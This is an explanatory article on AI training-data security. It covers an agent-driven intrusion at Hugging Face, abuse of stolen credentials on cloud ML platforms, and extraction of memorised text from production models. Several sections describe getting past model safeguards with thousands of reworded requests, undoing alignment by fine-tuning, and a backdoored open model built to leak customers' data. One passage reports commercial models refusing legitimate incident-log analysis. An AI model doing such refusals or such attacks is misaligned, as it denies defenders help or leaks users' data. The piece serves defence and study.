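The campaign involved 17,613 actions over four and a half days, an average of almost three a minute. A person can type that fast but could not keep it up through four nights in a row. The agents could also work in parallel and could keep trying after a few hundred failures.

In its timeline, Hugging Face wrote that AI agents let an attacker test more routes and replace failed ones faster. This makes obscure mistakes more dangerous, because defenders can no longer count on an unlikely route staying undiscovered. A human attacker with limited time might never have tried the HDF5 feature after the first approach failed.

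Those failures also make the attacker easier to notice. Each of the 84 refused attempts on Hugging Face's credential stores could have raised an alarm. The agents also repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilful moves with commands that made no sense, and left encryption keys behind. Elastic suggests using such habits to help investigate an alert, but advises against blocking activity based on them alone.

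The remaining difficulty is reading the evidence quickly enough. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through the intruder's log in hours, when it would normally have taken days. Forlini reported that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work because the log was full of real attack code. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own machines.

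This also kept the log, and the stolen credentials in it, inside Hugging Face. Sending the log to a commercial API could have left another copy of those credentials in the provider's stored prompts. Hugging Face now advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A small company may have to buy or rent powerful processors that it might never use.

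## What one valid login can reach on Azure, Google and Amazon training platforms

The intruder at Hugging Face had to exploit flaws in the company's software to get its first credentials. Researchers at IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to simulate attacks on them, started with working credentials and tested how much they could take from a training platform through its normal functions. In January 2025 Brett Hawkins and Chris Thompson published tests of Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, Google's Vertex AI and a smaller independent service, BigML. In June Hawkins added Amazon SageMaker and MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking models.

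Google has since folded Vertex AI into a larger product, the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*. Most of the research and parts of Google's documentation still use the old name.

### What the testers took

In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson start each attack with a common mistake. On Azure, a phishing message gets a data scientist to approve a login that the attacker started. On BigML, the attacker finds an API key left in public code on GitHub. The Vertex AI attack takes longer. After an employee runs malware from a phishing message, the attacker moves through the company's Windows network to a machine-learning engineer's computer and copies the Google Cloud credentials on it.

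Once an attacker has a credential, the attacks are much alike. The attacker checks that the credential works, lists the projects it can open, lists the datasets and models in them, and downloads the interesting ones. A data scientist's software makes the same requests every day. In the published examples, the testers took a private dataset from BigML and downloaded trained models from Azure and Vertex AI. On Vertex AI, they first had to export the model to a storage bucket that the stolen credentials could open, then copy the files from there.

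None of this depended on a software flaw, so the providers had nothing to patch. IBM also released the tool that automates these requests so companies could test their own defences. Criminals can use it too, though they could learn most of what it does from the platforms' manuals.

In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins listed the minimum permissions needed for several of the second-round attacks. Stealing a model from SageMaker takes only read-only access to SageMaker and to Amazon's storage service. AWS's standard read-only policy for storage covers every bucket in the account, so the same credential could also have copied the training sets. Companies tend to be relaxed about read-only access because the holder cannot break anything.

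Other attacks moved from one system to another. The testers used a data scientist's Azure login to open a notebook, a document for writing and running code, and found the password to the company's MLflow server in plain text. This gave them the models stored on the server. In another attack, a shared drive held a credential for the company's code repository, which the testers used to alter some training code. The company's automation fetched the altered code and ran it on a SageMaker machine, which gave the testers control of that machine without an AWS login. Hawkins notes that such machines often hold credentials for other systems in their environment variables, and sometimes hold the training data itself.

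Hawkins's team has carried out these attacks in simulations for clients, so they work outside a laboratory, but Hawkins does not report how many clients were vulnerable. The simulations start with a credential already stolen, so they do not show how hard it is to steal one. The Fireworks case suggests that it is often not very hard.

### How permission to run a job becomes permission to read data

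A thief who steals a login can copy any data its owner can read. On a training platform, the thief can sometimes copy more because of how jobs run.

A training job may continue for days after the person who started it has logged off, so it usually runs under a service account. The platform checks whether the person may start a job, and the storage service checks whether the service account may read the data, but often nothing checks whether the person may read it. Someone who cannot open a file can then write a job that opens it and copies the contents into the job's results. Security researchers call such a job a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has less.

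Google creates some of these accounts itself and calls them service agents. By default, Google Cloud runs customers' training code under one named the Custom Code Service Agent. According to Google Cloud's guide to replacing the defaults, the default service agent can access both Cloud Storage, which holds buckets, and BigQuery, a database for very large tables. This broad access lets a customer's first job run without anyone listing the data it needs.

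Code running on a cloud machine can usually get the service account's credentials from the provider's internal metadata service, so whoever controls the code can copy the credentials and use them outside the job until they expire. The Hugging Face intruder tried to reach this kind of metadata service but failed.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented travel insurer, moves to Google and keeps three datasets in one project. It hires a contractor to tune its reply model. The contractor has permission to read the support conversations and start training jobs, but not to open the other two datasets.

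| Dataset | Records | Contractor's own login | Job under the default account | Job under a narrow account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support conversations, in a bucket | 50,000 | Can read | Can read | Can read |
| Medical claims, in a bucket | 12,000 | Cannot read | Can read | Cannot read |
| Fraud investigations, in a BigQuery table | 3,000 | Cannot read | Can read | Cannot read |

A thief with the contractor's login can reach 65,000 records if jobs run under the default account. If they run under the narrow account, which can only read the conversations and write to one output bucket, the thief can reach at most 50,000. The 15,000 records that the narrow account can't read are the ones Larkfield would least like to lose. Stealing 50,000 records is still a serious theft, but narrowing the account further would stop the contractor from doing the work.

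The narrow account helps only if the contractor has to use it. If a job can start without naming an account, Google runs it under the default one, and if the contractor can choose any account in the project, they can choose the one Larkfield set up for its claims model. Moving the claims and the fraud table into separate projects is probably the simplest solution, because the default account's rights normally end at the project's boundary.

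On SageMaker, the customer chooses a role for each job and, in a hurry, can choose a broad one. A ready-made AWS policy lets a job list the contents of any bucket in the account but open files in only some of them. A thief can use the file names alone to work out where to look next. The AWS documentation also shows how to restrict a role to named buckets.

### Google's service agents

Several flaws disclosed since 2025 let people use a service account's rights without starting a job of their own. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) describes one in Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads a computation across a cluster of machines. A user with the read-only Viewer role could open the cluster's page in Google's console and click a link to a command line with full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine. The user could then get the Custom Code Service Agent's credentials and use them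 to read and write data in storage buckets and BigQuery. Google had limited the credentials so that they could not be used to change permissions.

The two researchers, from the security company XM Cyber, found a second route through Agent Engine, Google's service for running AI agents. A user with permission to update an agent could add code to one of its tools. When the agent next used the tool, the code could collect the credentials of the agent's service account. That account could read stored chats, the agent's saved memories and the project's buckets.

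Google told the researchers that both services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. The defaults had not changed when the researchers published in January 2026. Google's answer is easier to defend for Agent Engine, because permission to update an agent includes permission to change its code. It is hard to defend for Ray, because an administrator who gives an auditor the Viewer role has no reason to expect that the auditor can overwrite the company's data.

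In March, Unit 42's *Double Agents* described a similar problem with Agent Engine. The researchers deployed an agent built to give up its own credentials, which gave them access to every storage bucket in the customer's project and to some of Google's restricted software images. The credentials were also marked as valid for Gmail and Google Drive, but the account had no permission to open anything there. A company could be exposed in this way if it deployed an agent written by an outsider, since that agent would have the same default rights as one of its own.

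Google has since changed how customers deploy these agents and revised its documentation to explain which accounts the agents use. It also advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default account's access to storage, so customers who never read the new documentation may still be exposed.

### Azure's shared storage account

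On Azure, the weak point was the storage behind the platform. Surana (2023), in *Uncovering Azure's Silent Threats*, showed that an Azure Machine Learning workspace keeps notebooks, datasets, models, scripts and logs in a linked storage account. Surana had also found that the platform wrote credentials to some of that storage in plain text. An account key can open the entire storage account. Microsoft's *Inside the attack chain* (2025) rates such keys as particularly high risk when they grant full read, write and delete access.

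Orca Security, a cloud security company, found that the same storage account held scripts that the platform ran as part of its jobs. A researcher there created a user whose only permission was to read and write that storage. The user replaced one of the scripts, and the next scheduled job ran the new version under the job's own identity. In one set-up, the machine had single sign-on turned on, as it was by default, so the code could act as the person who had created the machine. That person owned the whole Azure subscription, which let the researcher make the restricted user an owner as well. NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* describes a related route, in which excessive storage permissions let someone run code in a colleague's notebook.

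Microsoft told Orca that the design was intentional and that it treats access to the storage account as equal to access to the machine. It clarified this in its documentation, then changed the design so that jobs now run from a saved snapshot of the code and later changes to the file in storage don't affect them. Orca considers the flaw essentially fixed. Microsoft also promised to turn off single sign-on by default in a future version. Orca still recommends restricting who can write to the storage account, because altered files could affect jobs set up later.

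### Two attacks that needed no login

Every bucket name in Google Cloud must be unique across all customers. Some of Google's software built names for customers' buckets from predictable parts, so an attacker could guess a name and create the bucket first, which is known as bucket squatting. The customer's software would then use that bucket without checking who owned it.

Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* disclosed the first such flaw in February 2026. It affected Vertex AI Experiments, a tool for comparing training runs, and could have let an outsider steal or tamper with another customer's models. Google fixed it without any action from customers. A second bulletin on the same day covered a flaw that let an attacker hide harmful code in a dataset or test results and have it run in a victim's notebook. Customers had to update Google's Python library to fix that flaw.

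The second squatting flaw was in that library's model-upload code. According to Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle*, the library built the bucket's name from the customer's project ID and region, and project IDs are often easy to find. A customer who had not chosen a bucket could therefore send a model to the attacker's bucket. That alone would have given the attacker the model and any training data it had memorised.

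The researchers also replaced the uploaded model with one that contained code. They had about 2.5 seconds before Google's service read the file, and their program made the swap automatically in 1.4 seconds. When the customer deployed the model, the code sent out the credentials of a service account in a project that Google manages. The credentials let the researchers read another model deployed in that project and list the names of the customer's BigQuery datasets and tables. They do not report reading the tables' contents.

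Unit 42 reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added random characters to the bucket name on 31 March and a check of the bucket's owner on 15 April. The faulty code runs on the customer's side, so companies have to update every notebook, automated build and training pipeline that uses the library (The Hacker News, 2026). A notebook that nobody has opened since March could still have the flaw.

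### Narrower accounts

The most direct defense against confused deputies is to give each job an account with few permissions. Google lets customers supply their own account for training jobs and agents. Customers should also choose its permissions themselves, because Google's ready-made roles "often contain more permissions than you need", according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*. On Azure, Orca recommends turning off single sign-on and giving the machine its own identity with few permissions.

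A company that runs hundreds of jobs a week could use one account per dataset instead of one per job. This would keep most of the benefit, because two jobs that read the same data expose the same data. Someone would still have to decide what each account may do and maintain those permissions, as Hugging Face would if it separated its conversion jobs.

Restricting account permissions gives less protection when the stolen credential has broad rights. BigML's API keys never expire, so a key left on GitHub works until someone replaces it. BigML lets customers create extra keys with limited rights, and a key that could only request predictions would not have let the IBM testers download a dataset.

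### Private endpoints and service perimeters

A private endpoint gives a cloud service an address inside the customer's own network. The customer can then close the public address, so that a credential stolen by phishing no longer works from the thief's computer. This would probably have stopped IBM's Azure attack, but it would not have stopped the Vertex AI attack if the thief had worked from the engineer's own computer, which was already inside the network.

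VPC Service Controls, Google's version of a service perimeter, puts a boundary around a group of projects. It can block requests from outside and stop software inside from copying data to an outside project. The second function matters more for training jobs. A hijacked job could still read the medical claims if its account allowed it, but the attacker would find it harder to send them to their own bucket. A perimeter might also have blocked the upload to a squatted bucket, because that bucket was in a stranger's project.

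The boundary has to cover every route by which data can leave. A job with ordinary internet access can send files to a website outside Google, which is one reason Hawkins and Thompson also recommend turning off external addresses on Vertex AI. Data scientists can then no longer install packages in their notebooks directly from the internet, and contractors need a connection to the company's network. Each exception the company makes for them creates another possible route for data to leave.

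### Why the customer's own encryption key does not stop an authorised thief

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all encrypt stored data and let customers control the key. The storage service decrypts files for any authorised caller, so a thief using an authorised login can read them without holding the key, although customers sometimes assume otherwise.

On Google Cloud and Azure, the storage service has permission to use the customer's encryption key, so a caller who is allowed to read a file needs no separate permission for the key. AWS requires the caller to have that permission. This can stop a login that has broad storage rights but no permission to use the key, such as the read-only login in Hawkins's SageMaker attack. It does not stop a hijacked training job, because the job needs permission to decrypt the data to train on it.

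Customer-managed keys are still useful because a company that discovers a theft in progress can disable its key and make the dataset unreadable to everyone, including accounts it has forgotten about. It can do the same when it leaves a provider. If it permanently loses the key, however, it also loses the data.

### Logs of who read what

Cloud providers routinely record changes, such as the creation of a bucket, but logging reads is often a separate setting. Google leaves read logging off by default for most services other than BigQuery, and AWS records the opening of individual files only if the customer asks for it. A company can therefore have months of logs and still be unable to tell whether anyone copied its training data. Hawkins and Thompson advise Vertex AI customers to turn on read logging.

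Hawkins's detection rule for SageMaker flags any user who, from one network address, lists the models, looks up the details of one and downloads files from storage, all within 24 hours. A thief could evade it by spreading the steps over two days, or by skipping the first step if they already knew the model's name. The rule will also flag some data scientists doing legitimate work.

Another approach is to learn who normally uses the data. Palo Alto Networks' *Suspicious AI Dataset Download* describes a system that monitors an organisation's logs for 30 days, then raises an alert when an account that doesn't usually work with datasets opens one. The company rates the alert as low severity, which seems right, since people who change jobs or start new projects can also trigger it. The alert might catch a thief using an accountant's login, but is less likely to catch one using a data scientist's,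 because data scientists open datasets routinely.

Logs are also more informative when each job has its own account. If every job at Larkfield runs under the default service agent, the storage log records that the agent read medical claims but may not record whose job it was. With separate accounts, if only the claims model's account should read those files, even one read by another account is worth investigating.

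The cost of logging reads depends on how the data is stored. A job that reads a million separate images produces about a million log entries on each pass, while reading Larkfield's conversations produces very few because they are stored in one file. A company with a large image collection might log reads only for its sensitive buckets.

### What official guidance covers

The NSA published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with the FBI, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sets out ten practices for protecting the data used in AI systems. About half of them help keep data confidential, but the longest parts of the document are about whether the data is trustworthy. Those parts focus on unreliable suppliers, poisoned data, which an attacker has altered to change how a model behaves, and data that drifts away from what the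 model learned. The agencies recommend checksums and digital signatures, which can show whether a file has been changed but not whether it has been copied by a thief.

Several of the ten practices do apply to the IBM attacks. The agencies tell organisations to classify data by sensitivity, set access controls to match, encrypt the data, and replace personal details with realistic substitutes where possible. Substitution would help Larkfield even if every other control failed, because the thief would get conversations about invented travellers. The agencies also advise treating an AI system's input and output as equally sensitive, which for Larkfield would mean guarding the evaluation records as carefully as the original conversations.

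The agencies do not discuss service accounts or the identity a training job uses. They refer readers to a general US government catalogue of security controls for ordinary precautions, so the omission may be deliberate. But the default account on a training platform is a specific and easily missed problem, and a data scientist is unlikely to learn about it from a general catalogue.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published newer advice with agencies from seven other countries, including the NSA, and updated it in March 2026. The agencies warn that organisations often keep training data in one place so that jobs can retrieve it efficiently. They tell organisations to find out who can reach their data, models and storage, and recommend giving AI software only the permissions it needs. But the section on training-data exposure covers only attacks that recover the data from a finished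 model. A company that wants to know which account its jobs run under must still check the provider's documentation, and Google and Microsoft clarified parts of theirs only after outside researchers had reported the problems.

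## Recovering training data from a model's answers

In most of the tests on cloud training platforms, researchers took models and datasets out of storage. A thief can also get training data from a finished model, because the model can reproduce parts of that data in its answers. This requires only permission to send prompts, which providers sell to anyone.

Extraction means getting memorised passages out of a model by querying it. Cooper (2026) points out in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that not everything a model has memorised can be extracted, so experiments tend to find only part of the memorised material.

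Membership inference is a more modest attack, in which the attacker already has a record, such as one person's hospital stay, and tries to work out whether the model's owner trained on it. The answer alone can be damaging. Suppose Larkfield trains a model only on claims for medical treatment abroad. Anyone who learns that a traveller's record was in the training set also learns that the traveller needed treatment.

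Researchers also need to distinguish memorised passages from coincidental matches. They usually count a match only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 38 words. A model that writes "at the end of the day" has probably not copied it from a particular source. But each extra word multiplies the ways the sentence could have continued, so chance is not a reasonable explanation for a 38-word match.

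### Testing for a single record

In 2017 Reza Shokri and three colleagues published a test of the prediction services that Google and Amazon then sold. A customer uploaded a table of records, and the service trained a model to sort new records into categories. For each new record, the model returned a confidence score for every category.

Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. To exploit this, the researchers trained imitation models on similar data. Knowing which records they had used, they trained another program to recognise how the models' scores for those records differed from the rest. They then used that program on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records. Guessing would have been right half the time. The program's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, and it was over 70% on a set of hospital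 records.

Such tests work much worse on the data used to build large language models. According to *Pandora's White-Box* (2024), earlier tests had performed so badly that some researchers wondered whether the task was impossible. The paper's own tests were hundreds of times better at finding training records with few false alarms, but the best ones needed measurements from inside the model, which a commercial API does not provide. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried some of the strongest known methods on language models they had trained themselves. In realistic conditions, the methods scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

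Testing whether a text was in a large model's training set is difficult, probably mainly because of scale. A web page may appear only once or twice among trillions of training tokens, so it leaves little trace. Two pages can also share so much wording that it is unclear what counts as being "in the training set". And someone who wants to prove in court that a company used their writing has to show how often the test would wrongly implicate a company that had not, which is hard to measure without a second copy of the model trained without that writing. A long extracted passage is much better evidence, because a model could hardly reproduce 1,000 words of a novel that was not in its training data.

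### Thousands of passages from ChatGPT

It is harder to extract text from a chatbot than from a model that just continues whatever it reads, because the chatbot's maker has trained it to answer helpfully and refuse some requests. This training is called alignment. OpenAI had aligned GPT-4 partly to stop it emitting training data, according to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a plain-language account by researchers who tested whether this worked.

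In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They developed their attacks in late 2023 and early 2024. Neither company publishes its training data, so the team merged four large public datasets into a searchable 9-terabyte index. They counted text as memorised if 50 consecutive tokens appeared word for word in the index. This test misses any training data absent from the index, including licensed and private material.

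The team first used an ordinary method, prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it returned belonged to memorised passages. For a related OpenAI model without the chatbot's alignment training, the figure was at least 0.85%, about 40 times as high. The two models were probably similar in size, so alignment seemed to be hiding the memorised text rather than removing it.

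The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a repetitive task that eventually made it produce unrelated text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was training data. With $200 worth of queries, they collected 27,171 different memorised passages, at less than a cent each. The model had produced more than 93% of them only once, which suggests that many more remained. They recovered only 23 passages from Gemini for $113, or about $5 each.

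OpenAI has since blocked the repetitive task. The team expects its other method, which used the fine-tuning interface, to be harder to fix. *Retracing the Past* (2025), which tried the method on open models, describes it as fine-tuning a model on public text until the model moves back towards its state before alignment. The fine-tuned ChatGPT produced training data in more than 23% of attempts. It could also reconstruct particular documents, including pieces of *New York Times* articles, according to Cooper, who worked on the study.

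In this attack, a customer fine-tunes an OpenAI model to extract text from the data OpenAI originally trained it on. A provider can screen the customer's examples, but the attacker can use ordinary public text, which looks harmless. OpenAI's decision to phase out fine-tuning should gradually prevent the attack on its models, though other providers still sell the service.

### Books from four commercial models

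The passages from ChatGPT were mostly short and came out at random. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract specific books. In August and September 2025 they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 on 13 books, 11 of them still under copyright in the United States.

The researchers gave each model the opening sentence or two of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more until it refused, it reached the end, or they had made their maximum number of requests. Gemini and Grok complied at once. For Claude and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get past safeguards by sending many slightly altered versions of the request, up to a limit of 10,000.

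Their measure was strict. They counted only nearly word-for-word passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. They also tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and as expected got nothing from it. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

| Model | Tries to get past safeguards | Share of book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
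|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, though GPT-4.1's 4% of Harry Potter was still about 3,200 words. The researchers tuned their settings separately for each model and mostly reported the best run, so the table is not a ranking of the models.

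GPT-4.1's low figure also understates how much it had memorised. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter, but the team recovered more by starting again at the beginning of each chapter. It also sometimes complied with a request it had earlier refused.

The team told all four companies about the method in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems after the 90 days.

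### Newer tests and an argument about counting

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on those models, describes its own version of the repetitive-task test, which used 3,750 prompts. The models drifted off the task about 59% of the time, and when they did, roughly 0.2% of what they produced was memorised text. Google found no personal information in the memorised text and reported that the models memorised significantly less than their predecessors.

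Yet Ahmed and colleagues extracted three-quarters of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro for less than the price of a coffee. The two results are compatible because Google tested at random, while the academics already knew the opening of a book that the model had probably seen many times. A low rate on a random test should therefore do little to reassure the owner of a particular document.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of passages from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, and reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 unrelated authors.

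Cooper thinks the headline figure is unsound. It counts any match of five or more words across 100 answers per excerpt, and a five-word match can easily happen by chance. The summaries given to the models also contained the names, the events and sometimes the exact wording. When the team fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer-written stories instead, its score on the same measure was still 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result the team had described as close to nothing. Cooper worked on both the ChatGPT and the book experiments, and so is criticising a rival method, but the objection is easy to check.

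A breakdown by Liu and colleagues largely supports it. In their tests across different authors, matches of five to nine words made up 77% of the text they counted as recovered. Runs of more than 50 words made up 5.6%, or about 3% of the average book. The share was much higher for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in such runs, and the longest run in the study exceeded 460 words. Neither chance nor a summary can explain passages that long. Fine-tuning does seem to bring out memorised text, but usually far less than the 85–90% figure implies.

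The attack is also expensive. Cooper estimates that the answers from GPT-4o alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 a book. The attacker also needed a copy of each book to write the summaries.

All the companies in these experiments have since released newer models, so the rates may no longer hold. The finding most likely to last is that alignment can hide memorised text without deleting it. Liu and colleagues saw this in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which is available with and without alignment. The unaligned version reproduced up to 2,680 words of a book. Alignment suppressed most of the memorised text, and fine-tuning brought much of it back.

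### Whether public text matters

A sceptic could say that nothing secret was stolen. Nasr and colleagues counted only text that they could find in public datasets. The books that Ahmed and colleagues recovered are in any large library and on pirate sites, and the researchers acknowledge that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

The researchers used public text so that they could check their results. If a model outputs a private email, an outsider cannot confirm that it is real. Models are trained on private and public text in the same way, so they can memorise both. Proprietary models are also trained on licensed and private sources that no public index covers.

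Some public text is also sensitive. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), Cooper's doctoral thesis, reports that 16.9% of the ChatGPT outputs the team checked for personal details contained memorised ones, such as names with phone numbers or addresses. A person can ask a website to take down an old page, but that won't remove what the model learned from it. Security Affairs' *Researchers devised an attack technique to extract ChatGPT training data* quotes the team's view that extraction should worry you more "the more sensitive or original your data is".

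Famous books are a poor guide to what happens to a private document that appears once in a huge training set. Liu and colleagues found that models reproduced more of a book the more ratings it had on the review site Goodreads, probably because popular books appear in the training data many times. A letter posted online once is much less likely to be reproduced than Harry Potter. The risk is different for a company's own fine-tuning data.

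### Why a small private dataset is more exposed

Larkfield's 50,000 conversations would be a tiny fraction of the data used to build a large model, but they are the entire dataset in a fine-tuning job, which may go through them several times. Fine-tuning is also the last stage of the model's training, and it trains the model to produce text like those conversations.

Fine-tuning data is worth more per page than general training data. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) notes that companies build these datasets by hand or by refining good existing data, and that the examples are pairs of instructions and responses. Because the format is regular, an attacker knows roughly what to ask for. If the original model is available, the attacker can also compare it with the fine-tuned one. Any differences in their behavior probably come from the fine-tuning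 data.

In *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, researchers at Harvard's SAFR AI Lab report recovering more than half of the training set from fine-tuned models. They had more information about the models than most APIs provide, so an ordinary customer would probably recover less.

The attacker has to be able to reach the model. On Bedrock, other AWS customers cannot query Larkfield's version. As long as only Larkfield's staff use it to draft replies, an attacker needs one of their credentials or the application's key. If Larkfield later makes it available through a public chat window, anyone can query it. The attacker still has to separate real records from invented ones, since a model trained on insurance conversations can also make up a convincing policy number. This is a serious problem for a blackmailer but hardly matters to a rival who wants Larkfield's style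 of reply.

#### Theft through a tampered model

Larkfield could also fine-tune an open-weight model, but the model may already contain a backdoor when Larkfield downloads it. In 2025 researchers showed that a model's creator can train it before release to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. This behaviour remains after a customer fine-tunes the model on private records. Once the customer puts the model into service, the creator only has to send it the instruction to extract questions from those records.

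The team tried this on two datasets and four widely used open models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. In realistic conditions, they perfectly recovered 76.3% of the customer's questions out of 5,000 examples. In ideal conditions, they recovered 94.9%. They also tested a way to detect the tampering, but an improved attack could get around it.

The experiment does not show that anyone has released such a model, but ordinary precautions would not reveal one. A malware scan looks for harmful code, and this behaviour is in the weights. A checksum confirms only that the file is the one its creator published, which does not help if the creator is the attacker. Larkfield's best protection is to choose a creator it trusts and restrict who can query the finished model. Losing the questions would be worst for Larkfield, because its customers put their medical details in them.

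### What a rate limit buys

Many extraction attempts fail, so attackers repeat them. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The part in brackets is the chance that one try fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* tries fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one works.

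| Number of tries | Chance if 1 try in 1,000 works | Chance if 1 try in 10,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Suppose a provider allows each account 100 tries a day, and one try in 1,000 works on average. An attacker with one account has a 10% chance of success on the first day and a 63% chance by the end of the tenth. The limit gives the provider about nine extra days to notice the attack. An attacker with ten accounts has a 63% chance on the first day, which removes that delay.

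In the book experiment, it took 258 tries to get past Claude's safeguards and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's. At 100 tries a day per account, an attacker with one account would have needed three days for Claude and 52 for GPT-4.1. With 52 accounts, the attacker could have made all 5,179 tries in a day.

An attacker can get around account limits by cheaply opening extra accounts under false names, or by buying access from LLMjacking gangs, whose gateways already spread requests across many stolen keys. Rivals who collect a model's answers to train their own models can do the same. Providers therefore try to link accounts that share a payment card or network address, or that send unusually similar requests. These checks can also flag innocent users, such as a class of students working on the same exercise.

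A strict limit also interferes with legitimate work. A Larkfield employee might send 50 prompts a day, so a limit of 100 would be comfortable for one person, but the reply-drafting application may send tens of thousands through a single key. The provider sees only the key, so Larkfield would have to count each employee's requests inside the application.

The independence assumption needs some care. If the model never memorised a passage, *p* is zero and no number of tries will produce it. If the model recites the passage readily, as Gemini did with Harry Potter, a limit of 100 tries a day is almost useless. Rate limits help most between these extremes. At the low odds in the table, cutting *p* to a tenth helps as much as cutting the number of tries to a tenth, and attackers cannot reverse the reduction in *p* by opening new accounts.

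### Filters and hidden scores

An output filter compares each answer with a list of protected text and blocks matches before the user sees them. Google has one for Gemini. Liu and colleagues sometimes received an empty response that named the book and the position of the matching passage.

Filters stop casual copying but are weaker against a determined attacker. Ahmed and colleagues also encountered Google's filter and got around it by changing how they made their requests. A filter that looks for exact copies misses a passage with a few words or punctuation marks changed, which can still reveal someone's medical history. A filter that also blocks loose matches will reject some innocent answers. Larkfield's replies all use the same standard sentences about excess charges and claim forms, so a loose filter could block half of them.

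The filter needs something to compare answers with. Liu and colleagues infer that Google must keep copies of the books in the systems that serve Gemini. For Larkfield, a filter would require keeping another copy of its 50,000 conversations next to a service that outsiders can reach. Larkfield could instead store scrambled fingerprints of short passages, which are harder to turn back into text but catch only exact matches.

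Providers can also limit the information they return with an answer. Some APIs return the probability the model assigned to each token. Developers use these probabilities to spot low-confidence answers, but attackers can use them to judge whether a record was in the training data, much as Shokri's team used confidence scores. SAFR AI found that attacks designed for full access to the weights still worked well with only the model's raw output scores.

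Returning fewer probabilities, or none, makes membership inference harder but does not prevent it. Shokri's team found that their test still had some success when a service returned only the category name. Withholding probabilities does less to prevent extraction, because Nasr and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues extracted training data from the text of the answers alone.

Rate limits, filters and hidden scores are part of the API, not the model. A thief who copies the weights, as the Fireworks intruder did with some unfinished ones, can run the model elsewhere without these protections. Only protection applied before or during training remains in the copied weights.

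### Removing duplicates

Models memorise repeated text far more readily than text that appears only once in their training data. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and two colleagues found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that appeared once. In the same year Katherine Lee and colleagues found that models trained on data without duplicates emitted memorised text a tenth as often.

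Removing duplicates from the training data is one of the few protections with almost no drawback. The dataset gets smaller, so training costs less, and the model usually works as well or better. Exact copies are easy to find, but near-copies take more effort, and the software needs a threshold for how similar two texts must be before it drops one.

Removing duplicate documents can miss repeated personal details in Larkfield's dataset. A traveller with a long-running claim might write in 12 times, giving the same policy number and diagnosis each time. Because no two conversations are alike, the software keeps all 12, and the model is trained on the diagnosis 12 times in every pass through the data. Larkfield could find such cases by searching for repeated names and numbers, then replace those details with invented ones.

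Making more passes through the data has a similar effect to adding more copies of a record. If a job makes three passes, the model trains three times on a record that appears only once. Larkfield can stop training earlier, once the model's replies to the held-back conversations no longer improve.

### Differential privacy

Removing duplicates lowers the risk, but nobody can calculate in advance by how much. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on the risk. Under it, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model if any one record had been missing. An attacker therefore cannot learn much about that record from the model, however many questions they ask.

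Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *M* be a training method that includes some randomness. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) is in *S*] + δ

The number ε limits how much one record can shift the odds, and smaller values give more privacy. The number δ allows for a very small chance that the limit fails. If both were 0, no record could make a difference, so the model could learn nothing from the data.

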